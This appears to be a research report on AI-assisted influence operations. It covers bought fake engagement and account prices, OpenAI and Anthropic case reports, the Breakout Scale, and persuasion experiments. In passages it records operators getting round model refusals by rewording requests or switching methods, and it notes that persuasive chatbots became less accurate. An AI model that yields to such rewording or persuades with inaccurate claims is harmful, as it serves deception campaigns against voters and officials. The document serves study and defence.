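The same team, at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, tested platforms' enforcement by buying fake engagement. In autumn 2025 it set up 28 accounts, published 126 posts and paid commercial sellers for followers, likes, comments, shares and views. It identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement, then checked how many had disappeared after five weeks and how much of the engagement remained after four.

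| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Bought engagement still there |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russia) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The average removal rate rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4%. That average gives each platform equal weight, and excluding VKontakte lowers it to 43%.

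The difference between the two columns matters more for anyone trying to gauge public opinion. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and on Bluesky none of the engagement disappeared. A platform can report many removals while the inflated engagement counts stay on the posts, where a reporter or a legislator's aide may see them.

The test posts were deliberately non-political and the fakes came from cheap commercial sellers, so the results may not apply to personas that a government has built up over years. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also used AI-generated posts for half of the test, and found no consistent difference in how fast the purchased engagement arrived. Their report includes findings from Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, about newer bots that join existing conversations with AI-generated text and images instead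 of spamming. Removal figures omit any of these bots that platforms miss, and the missed ones are probably the best suited to politics.

### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, to check that the account belongs to a person with a phone. Vendors with racks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a code in 197 countries on more than 500 platforms. The researchers found 17 vendors, narrowed them to the ten with the most traffic and use four at a time to calculate the index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

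In the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, the average was about $0.10 for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Without refunds, a customer of the first vendor pays nearly five times the advertised price for each working account.

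Prices indicate how easy fake accounts are to obtain, but not how many exist. Verification codes are expensive in Japan, for example, because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a higher price as partly a sign that a platform has become better at blocking fakes. Vendors also list millions of codes in stock for the US and UK, but these listings don't give a count of fake accounts either, because a code in stock hasn't yet been used to create an account and one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms.

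The Cambridge team looked at fake account prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. On average, the price of an account rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The team's explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator posing as a local needs a local number, while a fake Facebook account can come from anywhere.

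That explanation is plausible and accounts for the difference between platforms, but the evidence is indirect because the index doesn't show who bought the accounts. Prices could also rise because scammers are busier around elections, or because a messaging app tightened its checks before a vote. States may be largely missing from this market. Anton Dek, one of the researchers, said that states often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller sellers.

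LLMs don't affect the price of a phone number, so the index should remain usable as bots write better. But the number of accounts becomes a worse measure of activity, because each account can write more and hold conversations. The Cambridge announcement mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to do this.

Some buyers pay directly for inflated counts, such as views, instead of buying accounts. In the Riga experiment, €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten of the experiment's cryptocurrency payments and could reliably trace four. Even so, the study estimates that one seller based in Russia took in about $265,000 in two years.

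### How few accounts can reach millions

Facebook's internal data on the 2020 US election provides the clearest comparison of accounts, posts and reach. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 networks that hid who ran them and posted at least partly about politics. Thirteen met Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the other 36 were run mainly to make money. Together, the 49 networks had 4,101 Facebook accounts and published 81,729 posts. At least 36.8 million American adults, about 15% of Facebook's active adult users in the country, saw content from them.

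The number of accounts in a network was a poor predictor of how many people it reached. A group in Kosovo with one hijacked comedy page and six fake profiles reached more than 10 million people. Eight of the 49 networks reached fewer than 1,000 people. Three networks, including the Kosovo group, accounted for over 70% of the people reached across Facebook and Instagram.

Most of the reach of these three came from ordinary users who reshared their posts. Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, reached 1.3 million people through its own accounts and 13.4 million when reshares by outsiders are included. This doesn't take many resharers, as only 5.7% of the Facebook users who saw content from any of the networks passed it on.

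Most of the 15% of users reached saw very little of this material. Among study participants who saw any in the 41 days before the election, it made up 0.3% of their political content on average. Fewer than 1% of active users accounted for half of all views, a concentration similar to that of Russian tweets in 2016. The data come from an election held before LLMs could run convincing personas, and they cover only networks that Meta caught and whose records it kept. Several of the researchers worked at Meta.

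By contrast, a bot can post many replies that few people see. A typical reply from the network in *Digital Yard Signs* got several dozen views. The Insider reports 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views for the fast-typing US network, or about 38 views per reply.

### Fake views on Russian videos

Appel and colleagues could exclude the networks' own accounts from their count of people reached, but X users can't do this with the view count under a post. They could therefore mistake the inflated counts that Bloomberg reported in October 2026 for counts of real people. According to an excerpt in Political Wire, AI-fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other stars attacking Democrats began appearing on X in early September. Some urged people to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and scores of other clips made false allegations against Democratic candidates.

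Researchers had already linked such clips to Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation also known as Operation Overload. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 videos, collected by the monitoring project Antibot4Navalny, in which fake celebrities spoke under a CNN logo. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reported that in October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, told Politico that Russia was behind an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress.

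In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, from August 2026, Nazari and Smirnova describe how Matryoshka inflates the reach of its videos about the Swedish election. A seed account publishes the video, and a network of other accounts likes it, reposts it and generates views. Many of the accounts publish or boost a single item and then become inactive. Individual posts showed between 133,000 and 211,000 views and between 263 and 397 reposts. Nazari and Smirnova conclude that a substantial share of this reach was probably fake and that few real people engaged with the posts.

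At the price in the Riga experiment, the operators could have bought all of those views for €9 to €14 per post. Nobody has shown that they did, and some of the views were probably real. But a reader who sees 200,000 views under a video cannot tell whether they came from a large audience or were bought cheaply.

Earlier Matryoshka campaigns had the same weakness. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, called the operation's influence underwhelming in *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). Its posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like each, according to a summary of the findings in the Odessa Journal. Some of its TikTok videos had ten times more likes than views, which suggests that somebody had bought likes but not views.

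Nazari and Smirnova note that some earlier Matryoshka videos became much more visible after real influencers shared them.

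## Case reports on exposed campaigns

Because operators can buy views, investigators often judge an influence operation by whether anybody outside it passed its material on. Many use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed in 2020 for rating operations as they come to light. Nimmo later joined OpenAI's investigations team, and both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use the scale. It has six categories:

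- Category One: the material stays within one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: it spreads in several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media pick it up.
- Category Five: celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it leads to a policy response or some other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence.

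Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use the scale without measuring whether an operation changed its targets' behaviour. This makes the scale quick to apply, but an operation can get a high rating because its material spread, even if it persuaded no one. Even Category Six doesn't purely measure results, since a call for violence qualifies whether or not anyone acts on it.

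The ratings don't closely track audience size either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) put Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, at the top of Category Three because no mainstream outlet had amplified the material. The same report put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina at the low end of Category Four. That campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and its posts got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites had published its articles.

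Ratings can also be wrong. In 2024 OpenAI placed an operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledged later research showing that the partnerships were probably fictional.

### Staff and clients

The largest operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report came to light when a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. One status report listed 300 staff in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. The user described thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, many of them for harassing Chinese dissidents.

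The results look poor for an effort of that size. The user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. The unit was writing to its superiors, so it had little reason to understate how many posts reached that level.

In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched the internet for one of the campaign's hashtags and found few uses of it. The most-viewed video on a linked YouTube channel had four views, and the best-performing meme on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200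 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI may have missed posts that did better.

Other operators work for paying customers. A Rybar user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services and to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. One set of options for Madagascar included inflaming protests. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

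Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) recalls a commercial "influence-as-a-service" network that the company had exposed in 2025. That network ran more than 100 personas, and Claude helped decide when they should comment on, like or share real users' posts, as well as writing for them. The 2026 report adds nine cases, which Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

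| Operator, as Anthropic identified it | Main target | Scale or output | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking media coordinator in Bangui | Central African Republic | Daily radio content, forged government documents | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | US, Brazil, France, Democratic Republic of Congo | About 70 fake news sites, at least 8,913 articles | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm | Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts, one fake news site | Two |
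| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, worldwide | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |
| People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iran and abroad | Campaign plans, posts on over 100 channels | Three |
| One person in Gaibandha, Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Three |
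| People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Iranians at home and abroad | Fake personas, impersonation of a real activist | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Kenyan public | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| One operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Muslim Brotherhood, UN bodies, European politicians | About 300 accounts, one fake human rights group | Three |

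Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached anyone beyond the accounts and channels that carried them, which seems to fit the scale's definition of a Two. The Central African operation got a Four partly for broadcasting on an FM station that, according to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded. The MEK-linked operation broadcast on its group's own satellite and television channels but got a Two. Local news outlets also carried the Central African material, so the Four may still be right.

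The commercial operators had no fixed politics. The French network rewrote the same news story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, and Anthropic concluded that its stance depended on who was paying. The Kenyan operator wrote tweets praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same template to advertise shops. Those tweets were about as useful for gauging support for the minister as the shop adverts were.

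The Turkish firm's software sorted Malaysian voters by constituency, using census and electoral data, and let users set the number of artificial views for each target. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account, which would cost about €64 at the price in the Riga experiment. The firm's dashboards recorded millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these numbers because they came from the firm's own tools. The firm also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

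### What AI added

Several operators used AI to write posts. OpenAI found something close to a natural experiment in the Rybar case, where a user requested seven tweets in one prompt and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The sample is only six tweets, their wording differed, and some of the views may be fake, but the result fits the models of majority illusions in networks.

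Much of the work was office administration. The coordinator in Bangui used Claude to write contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score employees' articles, and to recommend whom to fire. The Iranian bodies used it for operating manuals and ministerial plans. Anthropic argues that such work would otherwise need a staffed office. If so, AI may lower the cost of running an operation more than it improves the posts.

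Some operators had automated much of their work. One operator in Gaibandha ran a program that requested fixed batches of fake headlines and stories, and another that scheduled the resulting videos weeks ahead. Anthropic counted 29 Claude accounts that this person had rotated between.

The MEK-linked case comes closest to the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. Its operators shared an AI agent whose long-term memory let it keep producing material without someone directing each session. They had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know about the impersonation. They also used it to compile profiles of people inside Iran. A human committee reviewed content, and Anthropic couldn't confirm how much genuine engagement the accounts drew. The case is some way short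 of thousands of personas adapting on their own, because it involved one convincing impersonation and a lot of human management.

The models' refusals slowed some operators. In the Central African case, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude declined, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building. These cases and the Takaichi campaign suggest that operators often respond to a refusal by changing their method or tool and continuing the campaign.

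### Americans who weren't

The Chinese-origin accounts behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company working for provincial governments, according to OpenAI. The account users asked for comments and comic strips about capacity auctions, in which grid operators pay generators to be available at peak demand. The comments blamed rising auction prices on data centres and AI, and argued that ordinary households would end up paying. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the comments on X, next to links to genuine news stories on the subject.

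A second group of accounts, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments accusing the US of seeking technological dominance. The operators specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. An apparently connected network on X posted false claims that hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data.

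OpenAI rated the activity Category One. Most posts got little or no visible engagement, and the company found no sign that prominent genuine accounts or other platforms had picked up the story about stolen data.

OpenAI had its own interests in the case. It needs data centres to train and run its models, competes with Chinese AI companies, and was itself a target of the campaign. In its report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure a foundation of US technological leadership and describes the targeting of data centres as significant, despite the tiny audience. None of this shows that OpenAI invented or exaggerated the campaign. If anything, the low rating is more believable because the company would benefit if opponents of data centres looked like dupes of a large foreign operation.

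Public opposition to data centres is real. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans said they would oppose a nearby data centre than a nearby nuclear power plant. A handful of unread posts can't explain that, but politicians can still cite the discovery of those posts against local residents who object.

### Fake experts and planted articles

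In October 2026, OpenAI compared the campaigns of the Russian and Iranian operators it had just banned. The campaigns that used the credibility of established media by placing stories there seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

In August OpenAI exposed an operation that was building its own credibility. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited an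 article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute.

The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, as well as hostile reports on countries that opposed the war in Ukraine. One report on Germany discussed the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, the nickname of Germany's former three-party government. A German or English writer would be unlikely to use the Russian word.

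Most posts promoting the institute got few views, while the network's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three. It found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators. An index like this may be most useful to its makers if an official or a journalist cites it, and OpenAI reports no such citation.

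The Russian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, got a good deal further. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented leader of the fake research centre in Latin America. The centre presented itself as a specialist in the Indian diaspora there, according to Antoniuk. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the fakes the same operators spread on the side:

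- In Ecuador, a TikTok video claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. A fact-checking outlet examined the claim in March 2026.
- In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May, a fake audio clip featured a supposed employee of the state water company, who warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

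The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the operation a Five, making it the first campaign the company had called high-impact.

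These are good examples of invented material drawing a response from officials, but not of officials misreading the public. The Bolivian government was denying a rumour about itself, and the Polish politician was reacting to a school event that seems to have happened. The operators' role is also in some doubt, because OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for other events they didn't cause. The Peruvian article confirms the event but not who arranged it.

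The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI rated it a Four. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of these journalists in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. One persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can publish without review. The articles often drew few comments. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce writing that legitimate outlets would accept.

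OpenAI's February report describes a similar case from Africa, where news websites ran articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. A photograph presented as him matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, outside researchers, including Graphika, linked the video to a Russian-aligned group called Storm-1516, which is known for videos of fake whistleblowers. The group had spread a similar false accusation against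 Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the 2024 campaign.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. If this number comes from the post's view counter, it measures views rather than people, and some of the views may have been bought. The number is still far larger than the audience of nearly every other item in these case reports.

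The falsehood then appeared in a more trusted source, the answers of AI systems. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI systems about accusations of sexual abuse against Talarico. Three of them repeated the invented story: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI Overview that Google shows above search results. The overview cited sources that didn't mention the accusations. Google and Microsoft didn't respond to NewsGuard's questions.

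The likely reason is that almost nothing else about the accusation was online yet. Researchers call such a gap a data void, and it is widest in the first hours, before reporters have checked a claim and published their findings. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, which may just have picked up what was there. Either way, a voter, reporter or aide who doubted the video and looked for a second source could have found the same lie repeated in an answer from Google.

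NewsGuard's check recorded what the chatbots produced that morning but did not measure how many people asked. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) describes a broader test by the research lab CASM Technology that also found the problem. Chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. The lab chose the questions, and the rate is presumably much lower for everyday ones.

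### Campaigns aimed at officials

The Israeli contractor Stoic's 2024 campaign targeted US lawmakers directly. Israel's diaspora ministry denied involvement. The New York Times reported that fake accounts posing as Americans urged members of Congress to keep funding Israel's military, focusing particularly on Black Democrats such as House minority leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senator Raphael Warnock. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), the campaign was one of five operations that OpenAI exposed that May, none of which scored above Two on the Breakout Scale.

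A rating of Two on the Breakout Scale doesn't tell us much about a campaign like the Stoic one. If 40 fake constituents comment under a senator's posts and the only person who reads all 40 comments is the aide who reports on constituents' mood, the operation has reached its intended reader, but the scale will still put it at the bottom. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but doesn't work as well for those that don't need wide exposure. Public accounts of the Stoic campaign don't establish whether any legislator's staff mistook the comments for constituents' views.

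As part of the plan against Takaichi, the user also suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone sent them, but such emails are hard to detect from outside because an AI company can't search politicians' inboxes.

Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to UAE government officials. Its operator copied the identity of a real human rights organisation and wrote testimony on the Sudan conflict for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. Two apparently independent witnesses may carry more weight with diplomats than thousands of posts would. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists.

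Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its overview of trends lists testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in its description of the case, the company says it can't confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. Delivery remains unproven until someone matches the drafts to speeches in the council's records.

### Which campaigns get caught

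AI companies catch operators who use their models, and these operators may not be typical. The Chinese police units did much of their work with models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't watch them. OpenAI learned of the programme because one of the units' employees preferred ChatGPT for editing. The Russians in Latin America likewise used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their bosses, and Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught.

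Case reports can give a distorted picture if investigators catch clumsy operations more often than skilled ones. Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 90 are clumsy and 10 are skilled. If investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and one in ten of the skilled ones, they will publish 46 case reports, 45 of them about clumsy operations. A reader would conclude that 98% of operations are clumsy, when the true share is 90%. If the skilled operations also have most of the audience, the reports will probably miss most of the reach.

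The bias could also run the other way, because outside researchers are more likely to notice a campaign that spreads. Anthropic banned several operators before they had built an audience, so the ban may explain their low reach as much as any lack of skill does. The company also picked its nine cases because they were notable or new, so we would learn little about influence operations in general by averaging their ratings.

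Almost everyone who describes these campaigns has an interest in them. AI companies want to look vigilant, but they also want the harm done with their products to look small. Firms that sell influence exaggerate what they can do, and firms that sell detection have a reason to find threats. Government investigators could have checked these accounts, but Drozdiak reports that the Trump administration has dismantled two US units that worked on foreign influence, one at the FBI and one under the Director of National Intelligence, arguing that they curtailed free speech.

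Some of these cases have been corroborated. OpenAI matched texts from ChatGPT word for word with posts on public accounts. Outside investigators tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved. This kind of evidence is strong on what operators produced, fairly good on who they were, and weak on what they achieved.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that measuring influence requires comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the campaign. None of these case reports makes that comparison. For the Talarico video, researchers would have to find Texans who saw it and similar Texans who didn't, and check whether the two groups came to think or vote differently.

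## Effects on beliefs and hostility: exposure studies and experiments

Two research teams have made that kind of comparison for Russia's Internet Research Agency, and neither found that its tweets changed what Americans thought. In experiments, however, a ten-minute chat with an AI system shifts people's opinions on a political issue by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. These findings can both be true because Twitter users could scroll past the agency's posts, while researchers paid the people in the experiments to take part in a conversation.

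### Americans with Russian tweets in their feeds

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. The polling firm YouGov questioned these people three times between April and October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find the IRA's posts among them. This method shows which posts a person could have seen, but not which they read.

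About 63% of the sample had at least one IRA post in their timeline, which implies a potential audience of 32 million Americans. But 1% of the users, or 15 people, had 70% of the exposures, and 10% had 98%. The study's totals imply that those 15 people averaged well over 100 Russian posts a day in their timelines. The median user had none in the last month of the campaign.

Most of these posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts. Even in that last month, when the IRA was busiest, the average user received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the material favouring Donald Trump mostly went to people who already supported him.

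Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines changed their answers more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in ideology, positions on eight issues such as the border wall with Mexico, how far apart people thought Trump and Hillary Clinton were, or voting. They estimated the effect on voting as a loss of 0.18 points for Trump, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78.

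Because a study can miss a real effect, the researchers also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This limit is fairly loose. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the limit would be 5 points, and most campaign adverts have far smaller effects.

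The limit on the campaign's effect on voting is tighter. In 95% of the researchers' simulations, the campaign gained Trump less than 0.7 points among these users, which they compare with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. That comparison needs two corrections. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so 0.7 points of switching would change it by 1.4 points. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, which reduces the change to about 0.3 points across the electorate. The researchers' conclusion therefore holds if Twitter users in Wisconsin resembled the sample and were about as likely to vote as other people.

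This study offers little evidence about hostility because it measured polarisation as the distance people saw between the candidates, not as dislike of the other side. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, did measure dislike. They used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They measured how warmly people felt towards the other party, and whether they would be unhappy to work with one of its members or have one marry into the family. They also used two measures of political views and two based on the accounts people followed. Interacting with an IRA account had no significant effect on any of the six measures.

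The study could easily have missed an effect, though. Only 44 people first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 people who never had. With groups of that size, the standard error of a simple difference is √(1/44 + 1/1,106), or 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.43 standard deviations here. Bail's team adjusted for earlier answers, which lowers the threshold, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as that of a typical political advert.

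A longer comparison, from 2016 to 2018, had 213 people in the exposed group, which lowers the threshold for a simple comparison to 0.21. It also detected no effect, even among the 67 people who had interacted with IRA accounts three or more times. But its only outcome was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

Another problem is that the people most likely to interact with IRA accounts mainly followed politicians and commentators from their own side, so they may have had little room to become more partisan. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* makes this criticism and cites a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, after IRA bots contacted them, though that evidence is also correlational.

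Both exposure studies cover only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian material. Neither study examined whether the posts led anyone to attend a rally. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to make Americans doubt the election by convincing them that the campaign had worked.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

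The IRA's staff had to write their own posts. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when a Russian operation began using AI to write its articles. Its site, DC Weekly, was a fake American news site with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The site revealed this by publishing notes that the model had added, including one explaining that the article took a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government.

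The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. It also covered a wider range of topics. The researchers' measure of diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, though they describe it as almost double. The operators also had the AI score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use. Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

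To test persuasion, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch, and asked how far they agreed with each article's main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The AI-written ones raised it slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible. The design largely follows *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues.

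AI therefore let the operators publish many more articles with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. It is unknown how many real readers the extra articles persuaded, because the people in the experiment read them as part of a paid survey. Most of the articles were probably background meant to make the site look real. The site succeeded with more than a dozen carefully invented stories, such as the false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim.

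### Opinions after a conversation with AI

The largest experiments on AI persuasion had people talk to a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

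The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group, while an August 2024 version shifted them by 8.6 points. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so it doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides.

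Several of the findings matter for influence operations:

- Telling the model about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average, so files on individual voters may be worth less to an operator than people fear.
- Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than moral appeals or storytelling. Each additional factual claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points.
- The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.
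- By generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, the researchers raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. This matched the older GPT-4o, and an operator can run a model of that size without an AI company noticing.

Results are similar for elections, at least where voters know less about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. These effects are larger than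 those of typical video adverts, and about a third remained after more than a month. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a fake account wouldn't tell them that.

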